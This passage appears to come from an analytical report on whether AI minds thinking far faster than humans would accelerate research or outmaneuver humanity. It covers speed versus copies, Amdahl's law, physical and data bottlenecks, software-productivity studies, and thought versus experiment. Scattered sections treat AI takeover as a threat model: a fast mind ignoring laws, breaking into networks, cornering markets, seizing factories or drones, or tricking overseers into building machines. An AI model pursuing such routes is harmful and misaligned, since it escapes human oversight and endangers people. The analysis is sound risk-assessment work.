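NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, and SlowCorp has less time, fewer staff and less talent. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing time, staff and talent slows progress that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. He expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times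 as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

Anyone who thinks that extra speed would hardly help has to explain why its benefits should run out just above the human level. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. They could ask the same question about their own researchers, and the fast company in their version would look much like an ordinary human one. If they concluded that extra speed would hardly help, they would apparently be wrong.

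Some objections question whether the comparison is fair. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that anyone would know what to do with them. AI research has developed methods that suit its present ratio of people to chips, so a company whose ratio suddenly changed would do worse than one that had always worked with the new ratio. The comparison should use a SlowCorp that had always worked that way, but the commenter had no idea how well it would do. Greenblatt concedes that a week may be an unnaturally short time for people to work on anything, since they need time to get started.

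Another objection is that researchers who are short of computing may gain little from extra speed, just as a farmer who is short of land gains little from extra water. Greenblatt replied that the computing used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, which makes it unlikely that research works only within a narrow range of balances between computing and researchers' speed. One commenter pointed out that the number of experiments near the largest scale hadn't grown similarly, and asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Greenblatt suggested that fast researchers could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size, but neither side had data that could settle the point.

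Like Amodei's country of geniuses, AutomatedCorp combines speed, numbers and ability, but Greenblatt's figures make it possible to roughly separate the effects of speed and numbers. To allow for duplicated work, he uses an exponent of about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers is worth only as much as making them 3.2 times faster. With 0.4, which he calls about the harshest penalty he has heard of, it is worth a factor of about 5, while the speedup itself is worth a factor of 50. These exponents are his assumptions, but with almost any value well below 1, most of the extra labour comes from speed.

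But his factor of 50 also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination, so the serial speedup s is at most about 17. Speed and numbers together multiply the labour by about 160, before counting any gain in ability, but he expects progress to go only 20 times faster.

Another commenter thought 10 was more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times and would be hard to manage. Someone else suggested that people were disagreeing about the shape of research. If discoveries form a long, narrow chain, extra workers can't help much, but if they form a wide tree, workers have many ways around a slow step. This is the same question as how large T/C is, which no one in the discussion had measured.

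### Advantages of the many

A crowd is useful partly because its members make different mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored by treating them as identical workers. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A single mind that repeats its own mistakes may still be right only 60% of the time, even if it tries the question many times.

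Human mistakes aren't fully independent either, since people read the same books and copy one another. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. A crowd of millions can therefore contain much less variety than its size suggests, though its average is still better than a single estimate.

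People also know things they have never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that every successful laboratory had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. A mind at s = 10,000 could read every paper on the subject in an afternoon and still lack what those people knew.

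Other knowledge is local and soon out of date. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on countless facts of this kind, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Prices let people respond to these facts without anyone collecting them all. A fast mind could benefit from prices too, perhaps by reading them before anyone else, but it couldn't work out by thought alone why a price had changed.

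A fast mind can reduce the crowd's advantage in specialization by studying many subjects itself. At s = 10,000, it has time in one calendar year to study 8,760 subjects for 10,000 hours each. If it could remember them all, it might notice connections that separate specialists miss. It would still lack the skills that come from handling real materials, patients or customers.

A crowd can also try many things at once. Suppose each attempt takes a calendar year and has a 1% chance of success. If 300 independent teams make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. A mind that could make only one attempt at a time would wait 100 years on average, however fast it thought between attempts. If the attempts required only thought, it could make them one after another in much less time.

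All these advantages depend on people working on the problem. If only 1,000 people work on it and λ is 0.5, a mind at s = 32 would keep up with them. More people could join, but they would need training first, which is when Brooks's law applies.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing the World's moves by vote. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, and the World had 30 hours to analyze and vote.

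Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a team of internet voters in 1996. This time the organizers recruited four young players, including 15-year-old Irina Krush, to recommend moves. The idea apparently came from Kasparov himself, according to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999).

Krush became the team's unofficial coordinator. She maintained a tree of possible moves and replies, adding ideas and refutations from the team's online forum, so contributors could build on one another's work instead of repeating it. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. *Kasparov versus the World* argues that the team became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. That judgement is hard to verify from one game, but Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

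Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Computer analysis later showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move. It made the losing mistake on its 54th, when voters followed Krush's advice over that of another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, whose move would have held the draw. Following one coordinator had made the team much stronger, but it also exposed everyone to her mistakes. Later crowds haven't always done as well. McShane (2024) gives the moves of a more recent game in which the former champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated the World in 24 moves.

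Kasparov's game against the World is good evidence that coordination can make a crowd better than its best members. But Kasparov thought at human speed and had less time per move than his opponents, so the game is poor evidence about the effect of thinking faster. He won because he was an exceptionally good player. He also consulted two other players at times, and the World used chess programs, so it wasn't purely a contest between one human mind and many.

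A test of speed would give a typical voter, rather than a champion, thousands of times as long to think. On the most favourable of the earlier estimates for human players, having a thousand times as long would raise a good club player's rating by about 930 points, still some 300 points below Kasparov's.

### More speed or more copies

Anyone who runs an artificial mind can often use the same hardware to run one copy faster or more copies slower, a choice Kasparov didn't have. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that about 10 H100 chips could run one AI researcher at 50 times human speed. The same chips could run 50 researchers at human speed, with a fifth of a chip for each. With that trade-off, the fast researcher is the better choice for most research. If λ is 0.5, the 50 slow copies make progress only about seven times as fast as one of them, and they match the fast researcher only if λ is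 1.

In practice speed usually costs more than numbers. A chip running a language model is most efficient when it handles many requests together, and a single fast copy leaves much of its capacity idle. (Greenblatt and Lifland leave this out of their figures.) Suppose that one copy at speed s costs s^k times as much to run as one at human speed, where k is greater than 1. A budget that would pay for B copies at human speed then pays for B / s^k copies at speed s. Together they make progress at the rate

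s × (B / s^k)^λ = B^λ × s^(1 − kλ)

More speed helps as long as kλ is less than 1. This means that doubling the copies' speed is worthwhile if it multiplies the cost of each copy by less than 4 when λ is 0.5, or by less than about 2.5 when λ is 0.75. So the uncertainty about λ affects the owner of such a mind as well as its human rivals.

Extra hardware also speeds up a single mind only up to a point, after which it can only run more copies. AutomatedCorp devotes the equivalent of two million chips to running its researchers. If 10 chips give s = 50, two million would give a single mind s = 10 million if speed grew in proportion to the number of chips. But each step in a chain of thought has to wait for signals to cross the machine, and as Sandberg notes, light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond. A mind spread over several buildings would spend most of its time waiting for signals.

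Large developers would therefore probably have many fast minds rather than one. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Copies of one mind would tend to share the same blind spots, so they would lack some of the advantages of a human crowd. But they might be easier to coordinate, since they could exchange notes in full and would already know how the others think.

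The best arrangement also depends on the task. A single fast copy is better for a long proof or a negotiation with one opponent, while many slower copies are better for talking to thousands of people or testing many unrelated ideas. An owner could run a few copies at full speed to make a plan, then thousands of slower ones to carry it out.

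## Waiting for the physical world

Copies of a fast mind can divide phone calls and programming among themselves, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster or get a lorry through traffic sooner. A bottleneck is a step like these, which limits the whole project because faster thinking doesn't shorten it. How much bottlenecks matter depends on how much of the project is thinking.

### Amdahl's law

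In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. The same reasoning works for a fast mind, with thinking as the part that speeds up. Suppose a project takes a person one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes on thinking. A mind with speedup factor s does the thinking in p/s, but the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

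1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p), which it can never exceed.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the limit with a shopping trip. The shopper spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster, falling from three hours to 1.2. No vehicle could bring it below one hour, because choosing the groceries still takes that long.

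Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the best-known defenders of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept this limit on their website. They add that it is weaker than the analogy suggests, because good thinking can shorten or replace many tests.

A twelve-month project with nine months of thinking and three of waiting can never run more than four times faster. At s = 10 it takes 3.9 months. At s = 1,000 the thinking takes about six and a half hours, but the project still takes three months. With other shares of waiting, the whole project speeds up by these factors:

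| Share of time spent waiting | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

For a project to run a thousand times faster, waiting must make up less than 0.1% of the original time, which is under nine hours in a year-long project. The mind must also think well over 1,000 times faster. If it thinks 1,000 times faster and waiting makes up 0.1% of the original time, the project runs only about 500 times faster.

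When waiting takes up a large share of a project's time, a modest speedup brings most of the possible gain. With a quarter of the time spent waiting, s = 10 makes the project three times faster, and raising s further could increase its speed by only about another 30%. For such a project, it hardly matters whether a mind runs at Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed or at Critch's 10 million. Cutting the waiting in the twelve-month project from three months to two would help more. The project would then take 2.9 months at s = 10, while an infinitely fast mind that had to wait three months would need three.

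### Idle time and overlapping work

The value of p depends on the longest chain of steps that thinking can't shorten, including steps during which people do other work. It is easy to get p wrong by counting only the time when people are idle. Suppose a research team spends a year analysing old results and writing papers while a six-month animal trial runs in the background. The project looks like pure thinking because nobody is ever idle, but a fast mind would finish the analysis early and then wait for the trial, so it could at most halve the project's length.

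A mind can also work on other projects while it waits. At s = 1,000 it could start a new twelve-month project every six and a half hours and have more than 300 under way at once. It would complete a thousand times as many projects in a year as an equally busy person, although each one would still take three months. This would be a huge advantage for a mind with many unrelated ideas to test, but much less useful if each project depended on the result of the one before, or if the mind needed one particular result before its opponents acted. Running 300 projects may also take 300 laboratories, which a mind with a household's savings can't afford.

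The fraction of a project's time that faster thinking can shorten, p, also depends on whose thinking speeds up. If a project waits a month for a committee's approval, a mind that needs that approval has to wait the month too. If the mind could do the committee's work itself, most of the month would become thinking time and shrink with the rest. So p may be much lower for an AI tool that helps one employee than for a mind that replaces the whole organization. Nobody has a good general estimate of either value.

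### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, however much of it there is:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to answer. Many experiments also have to follow one another, because each builds on the last.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them only by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
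3. Intrinsic complexity. This includes the limits on forecasting chaotic systems.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, clinical trial requirements, habits and governments hold back changes that would work technically. Amodei mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

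A slow outside world adds to the waiting time in Amdahl's law, and so do missing data if someone has to collect them. Chaos makes extra thinking time less useful. A mind could spend a subjective century predicting the weather six weeks from now and barely improve its forecast. The speed of light also adds waiting time by delaying messages, and physical limits on energy and chip density restrict how large s can be.

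The constraints that people impose depend most on what the mind is trying to do. Amodei was writing about the good that AI could do, and he assumed a system that would not want to break laws or harm people. A mind trying to outmaneuver humanity might ignore the rules on clinical trials or building permits. It would still have to wait for anyone whose help it needed, and breaking rules could alert people to its plans.

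Amodei also argues that a limit that is absolute in the short run may give way in the long run, for example if researchers find a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. Some readers of the essay go further. They doubt that anyone can be confident a bottleneck has no way around it, because a fast mind could put more thought into looking for a way than civilization has put into any subject. That doubt is reasonable about the long run, but the mind would still have to get through the existing bottleneck while it built the alternative.

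### Slow actuators

Sandberg explains why the world seems sluggish to a fast controller. A command has to reach the actuator, the actuator has to respond, and a signal has to bring back news of the result. If the actuator has size L and signals travel at speed v, the signals take 2L/v seconds to go there and back. In many physical systems the response also takes a time proportional to size, which can be written as K × L, where K is a measure of sluggishness. The total delay in seconds is

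(2/v + K) × L

A processor running at f cycles per second completes f cycles during each second of delay, so the delay in processor cycles is

(2/v + K) × L × f

Sandberg's article appears to divide by f instead of multiplying. Dividing would mean that a faster processor waits for fewer cycles, which contradicts his conclusion, so it is probably a slip.

A robot arm one metre long might take a tenth of a second to respond to a command. Signals at two thirds of the speed of light travel along it and back in 10 nanoseconds. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes 10 cycles while the signals travel and 100 million while the arm responds. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human would have about 17 subjective minutes to think before the arm responded. If the mind ordered a loaded ship to stop and the ship took 15 minutes, the mind would wait 104 subjective days.

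Signal delays matter more over long distances. Optical fibres carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message to the other side of the world and back takes at least 0.19 seconds. A person would barely notice that delay, but for a mind at s = 10,000 it would last more than half an hour. A mind controlling a machine that far away would have to send instructions covering a long stretch of subjective time in advance, or leave a fast program beside the machine to handle surprises.

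Smaller actuators respond sooner. If response time is proportional to size, an arm one millimetre long responds in a ten-thousandth of a second, which at s = 1,000 feels like a tenth of a second. A human-shaped body would have to be less than two millimetres tall to feel normal at that speed. It might be able to work on tiny components, but it couldn't carry a crate or open a door. Sandberg concludes that fast computation is most useful to small systems in intense environments, and less useful to large systems that have to work with weak and uncertain signals.

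Moving large objects faster also takes much more energy. Kinetic energy is half an object's mass times the square of its speed, so moving an object 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. A 10-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy. At 100 metres per second it has 50,000, as much as a one-tonne car at 36 kilometres per hour. The motor would also have to deliver this energy in a hundredth of the time, so it would need a million times the power. Ordinary machines would break long before that. If a mind took over a factory or a fleet of drones, the machines would therefore move no faster than before, though the mind could plan each movement better and waste less time between movements.

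### Dim sensors and late news

A fast mind also has trouble seeing what is happening, because a sensor that takes more samples per second collects less energy in each one. Suppose a detector receives a million photons per second. At 100 samples per second, each sample contains about 10,000 photons, and random variation in their arrival makes the measured brightness vary by about 1%. At a million samples per second, the average sample contains one photon, and 37% of samples contain none. The mind could combine 10,000 samples into a clear picture, but it would then get only 100 pictures per second. It could also use a brighter light or a larger sensor if it had control over the scene.

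Much of the information a plan depends on arrives far more slowly than light. A company publishes its accounts every three months, and a witness may not mention something until the next day. Sandberg suggests that in a world of fast computers, decisions will be delayed mainly by missing information rather than by calculation. A mind could act before the information arrived, but at greater risk.

Checking that something works can take a long time for the same reason. Sandberg notes that finding faults in software usually requires testing it for a time proportional to the average time between failures. If a program fails about once a month because of something its users do, a fast mind may have to wait months to see enough failures, unless it can find the fault by reading the code. Thinking faster between failures would not shorten the wait, although using more testers would.

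Extra speed can also lose much of its value once a decision is fast enough for its purpose. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, later gains in speed have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. The earlier chess results are similar, since extra time led to better moves but fewer additional wins. But a decision that comes slightly too late may be useless, so a speedup that makes it arrive in time can be very valuable.

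### Faster coding and slower releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI tools have greatly sped up programming and developers' work leaves detailed records. It also needs little heavy machinery, so physical delays should slow it less than most work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

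The later stages of production grew much less:

| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it joins the main code, and a release is a version packaged for use. Developers produced about 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them, but the data can't show which.

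To describe the bottleneck, the economists estimated the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and their estimate was 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that multiplying the AI's output by X multiplies the stage's output by

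(½ × X^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Even if X is infinite, this comes to only 1.26. Amdahl's law has the same mathematical form with an elasticity of 0.5, and would allow a doubling if the weights were equal. The estimate therefore suggests that software has a tighter bottleneck than a simple split between fast and slow work would imply.

The comparison may be biased because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, and the matching may not have removed every difference between those who did and those who didn't. A release can contain one small correction or a year of new features, so counting releases may miss gains in their size or quality. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, had no data on software that companies build for their own use, and warn that the results may not extend beyond software.

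The study's most important limitation as evidence about a faster human-level mind is that the main bottleneck was other people's thinking. Reviewing code and deciding what to release are mental work, and a mind as able as a capable programmer could do both at its own speed. In Amdahl's terms, the tools sped up only part of p. The study is good evidence that speeding up one mental task does much less for the final product than for the task itself. It is much weaker evidence about a mind that does every mental task faster, though such a mind would still need people to try its apps.

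### Reviewers who couldn't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when writing code outpaced reviewing it at a medium-sized software company. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers' main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

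Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used the tools and roughly doubled only after nine months. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending is only a rough measure of how much work the AI did, but the difference suggests steeply diminishing returns.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI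 also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from their first human review to completion.

So the company partly removed the bottleneck by accepting less human checking. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But that measure would miss faults that appear slowly or make the code harder to maintain. A fast mind could also skip checks, but it would be just as uncertain about what it was missing.

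The company is a favourable case because it has many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. He and his colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Old code contains years of decisions that its programmers may never have explained, so writing faster may not help much with understanding it. As with RE-Bench, the tools differ from people in more than speed, so the study is only indirect evidence about a faster human mind.

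### The pace of AI research

AI research is a closer test, because an AI company has strong reasons to use its best systems wherever they save time. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The card describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

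METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model to assess whether using it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic says the results of external testing are consistent with its own conclusion. METR drafted its summary independently, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

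AI could do a large minority of a research organization's work extremely fast without doubling the organization's overall pace. If half the work still proceeds at its old pace, no speedup of the other half can double the pace of the whole. An AI system working at s = 10 would have to take over about 56% of the work to achieve a doubling, and at s = 100 it would still need just over 50%. The lack of a doubling therefore doesn't mean that AI brought no gain or that the systems were slow.

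The finding is also compatible with AI that often fails at the harder parts of research, as Anthropic's comment about its scientists and engineers suggests it does. The finding doesn't distinguish this lack of ability from time spent waiting for experiments or people. A mind with all the abilities of a good researcher wouldn't fail in this way, but it would still have to wait for a training run to finish before studying the result.

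## Whether thinking can replace experiments

A fast mind could avoid much of this waiting if it could work out the result of an experiment without running it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, that thought can rarely do this. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He was answering predictions that a smarter-than-human AI would need only hours to work out how proteins fold, and would order proteins by email and have molecule-sized machines within days. One text he quoted said that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it." If that were true, speed alone would be enough, because a mind at s = 10,000 has 300 years to think every eleven days.

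Kelly replied that thinking can't supply missing data. Reading every paper on how cells age wouldn't explain it, he argued, because the papers don't contain the answer. Like Amodei, he said that greater intelligence can't replace a collider in particle physics. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, however quickly someone analyses the results. He accepted that a superintelligent AI would speed up science and could simulate cells much faster than real ones grow. But someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

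Such waits become extremely long in subjective time. The table below uses textbook figures for the two kinds of cell. The other figures are the length of the US National Toxicology Program's standard cancer study in mice, the US Food and Drug Administration's range for the length of late-stage (Phase 3) trials, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's average time for making a finished wafer of chips.

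| Process | Calendar time | Subjective time at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A well-fed *E. coli* bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 4.6 months |
| A human cell divides in a dish | 24 hours | 27 years |
| A wafer passes through a chip factory | 12 weeks | 2,300 years |
| A cancer study in mice | 2 years | 20,000 years |
| A late-stage clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | 10,000 to 40,000 years |

Some of these delays are easier to shorten than others. A well-fed bacterium already divides about as fast as its chemistry allows, but a wafer spends part of its twelve weeks in production waiting between machines. A clinical trial often lasts years because doctors have to recruit patients and then wait until enough of them have recovered or fallen ill, so a larger trial can sometimes finish sooner.

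A fast mind might outmaneuver humanity without running any laboratory experiments. Kelly's main example was the defeat of ageing, which needs new biology, but breaking into a computer network or cornering a market doesn't. His conclusion that his readers could relax therefore doesn't follow for a contest between such a mind and humanity.

### A civilization with time to think

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in a short story from the same year, *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit per second. They stop about seven weeks later, after 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The bits form a picture, and a second picture arrives ten years later.

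The pictures are frames of a video from a larger universe, whose inhabitants are running ours as a simulation. After four frames, Earth's physicists have a theory that predicts the fifth. Eventually people get onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. By then, half a billion years have passed on Earth and three days for the aliens since the two sides began to talk. That makes s about 60 billion, or 6,000 times Critch's factor.

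The story is poor evidence about speed alone, because its Earth has the same mix of advantages as Amodei's country of geniuses. That Earth also has a whole universe to build computers and run experiments in, while a mind in a data centre has only the hardware it can get. Yudkowsky also invented the aliens' physics, so he could decide that four frames were enough to discover it.

The story illustrates a serious claim, that a better reasoner could learn much more than people do from the same observations. A single yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of what a reasoner considered possible, and people fall far short of this limit. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

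### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined this suggestion in detail and concluded that it was wrong or at least misleading. A few frames can reveal a surprising amount. If an apple turns slightly between two of them, the markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. But the gains soon shrink, and the 2,001st frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

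Even Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another, would be hard to find this way. Two 100-gram apples falling half a metre apart attract each other with a force of 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons. Each accelerates towards the other at 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared and moves about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too low, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the camera's picture covers a width of one metre with 1,920 pixels, each pixel spans about 400,000 times the distance each apple moves. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

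Many other theories fit the video equally well. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Apples might carry something like an electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as an apple, so a mind that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to choose it.

Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's takes still more specialized data. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. A video of an apple shows neither effect. titotal also gave readers pictures of an apple and some grass to study, then revealed that both were computer graphics from software that used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

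Yudkowsky allowed that general relativity might be only one of several hypotheses. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it, so a mind could think of the theory without any astronomy. Some readers add that Einstein's equations may look simple to a mind used to curved spaces. In reply, titotal argues that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the mind can get usable knowledge from the frames. Thinking faster gives a mind more time to invent theories, but it doesn't provide the observations needed to choose between them.

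titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little to work with. An AI that can read the internet can simply look up general relativity, along with every other law it is likely to need. What it may still lack are particular facts, such as which software a certain hospital uses, and the laws of physics don't settle those.

### Rules that fit the same measurements

The apple video is an example of underdetermination, which means that the same observations fit more than one theory. A small example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose researchers give a drug at doses of 1, 2 and 3 milligrams and measure effects of 2, 4 and 6 units. The obvious rule is that the effect y is twice the dose x. But the measurements fit this rule equally well for any value of c:

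y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At 4 milligrams, the predicted effect is 8 + 6c, which is 8 if c is 0, 14 if c is 1, and 2 if c is −1. A mind could study the three measurements for 10,000 subjective years without learning which prediction is right, but a fourth measurement, at 4 milligrams, would be enough to find out.

Thinking still helps somewhat here. The mind might prefer the straight line because it is simple or because similar drugs behave that way, although the effects of real drugs often stop following a straight line at higher doses. It could also see that repeating the test at 2 milligrams would not show which version of the rule is right, since every version predicts an effect of 4 there.

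A system can also make excellent predictions without finding the right rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets. It predicted future orbits almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one slice of the data to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the model even with up to 20 billion tokens of training data. Newton found the law with far less data, so the failure probably reflects how this model learned and is weak evidence about a mind that can reason as people do.

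### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more practical case than the alien story does. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists several ways an AI could spend less time waiting for experiments, most of which require more than fast thinking.

| Way to wait less | What speed contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old results | Time to read and compare them | Results that contain the answer, and the concepts to recognize it |
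| Find a quicker test | Time to look for one | A quicker test that is reliable enough |
| Run many rough tests at once | Little, once someone has planned them | Equipment, materials and money |
| Combine several tests in one | Time to untangle the results | Skill in design and statistics |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Time to design for every guess | The right guess on the list, and the means to build it |

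The builders of the GPS satellites used the last of these methods. They designed the system to work with or without Einstein's correction to its clocks. This is easy with only one uncertainty, but with ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties, a device would have to work under 1,024 combinations.

Choosing better experiments can save a lot of time. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. If every result rules out half of the remaining explanations, about 20 experiments are enough. A less skilful researcher who rules out only a quarter each time needs about 48. If each experiment has to wait for the last, the better choices shorten the work from four years to 20 months. A fast mind of ordinary ability might achieve some of this saving by considering thousands of possible experiments before choosing one. But even the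 best choice of yes-or-no experiments couldn't reduce the wait below 20 months.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. Whether it could depends on how much each experiment can reveal. Ten yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, while ten measurements with 1,000 distinguishable values each could distinguish 10^30.

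*Think Twice* also proposes making experiments smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a researcher could drop a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall of 56 metres takes 3.4 seconds, and a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 milliseconds, so the smaller experiment is over 2,000 times faster. This works well for falling objects, but cells are already small, and studying ten of them instead of a million doesn't make them divide any sooner.

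Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in its last two years. The project is good evidence that people can ease a bottleneck by working on it. But that fast progress came only after eleven years, and the whole project took only 13% less time than planned.

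Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest example is Einstein. They say it took eight years for anyone to test general relativity on new data, by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919. The wait was actually about three and a half years, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. In 1911 he had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and he reached the right figure in 1915 by developing the theory further, before the eclipse photographs confirmed it. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, careful thinkers already had good reason to trust the theory because it explained Mercury's orbit.

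Thought replaced an experiment in Einstein's case, but only because astronomers had been measuring Mercury's orbit for generations. He was also an exceptional physicist, and nobody knows whether an average one with 10,000 times as long to think would have found general relativity.

### Simulating the experiment

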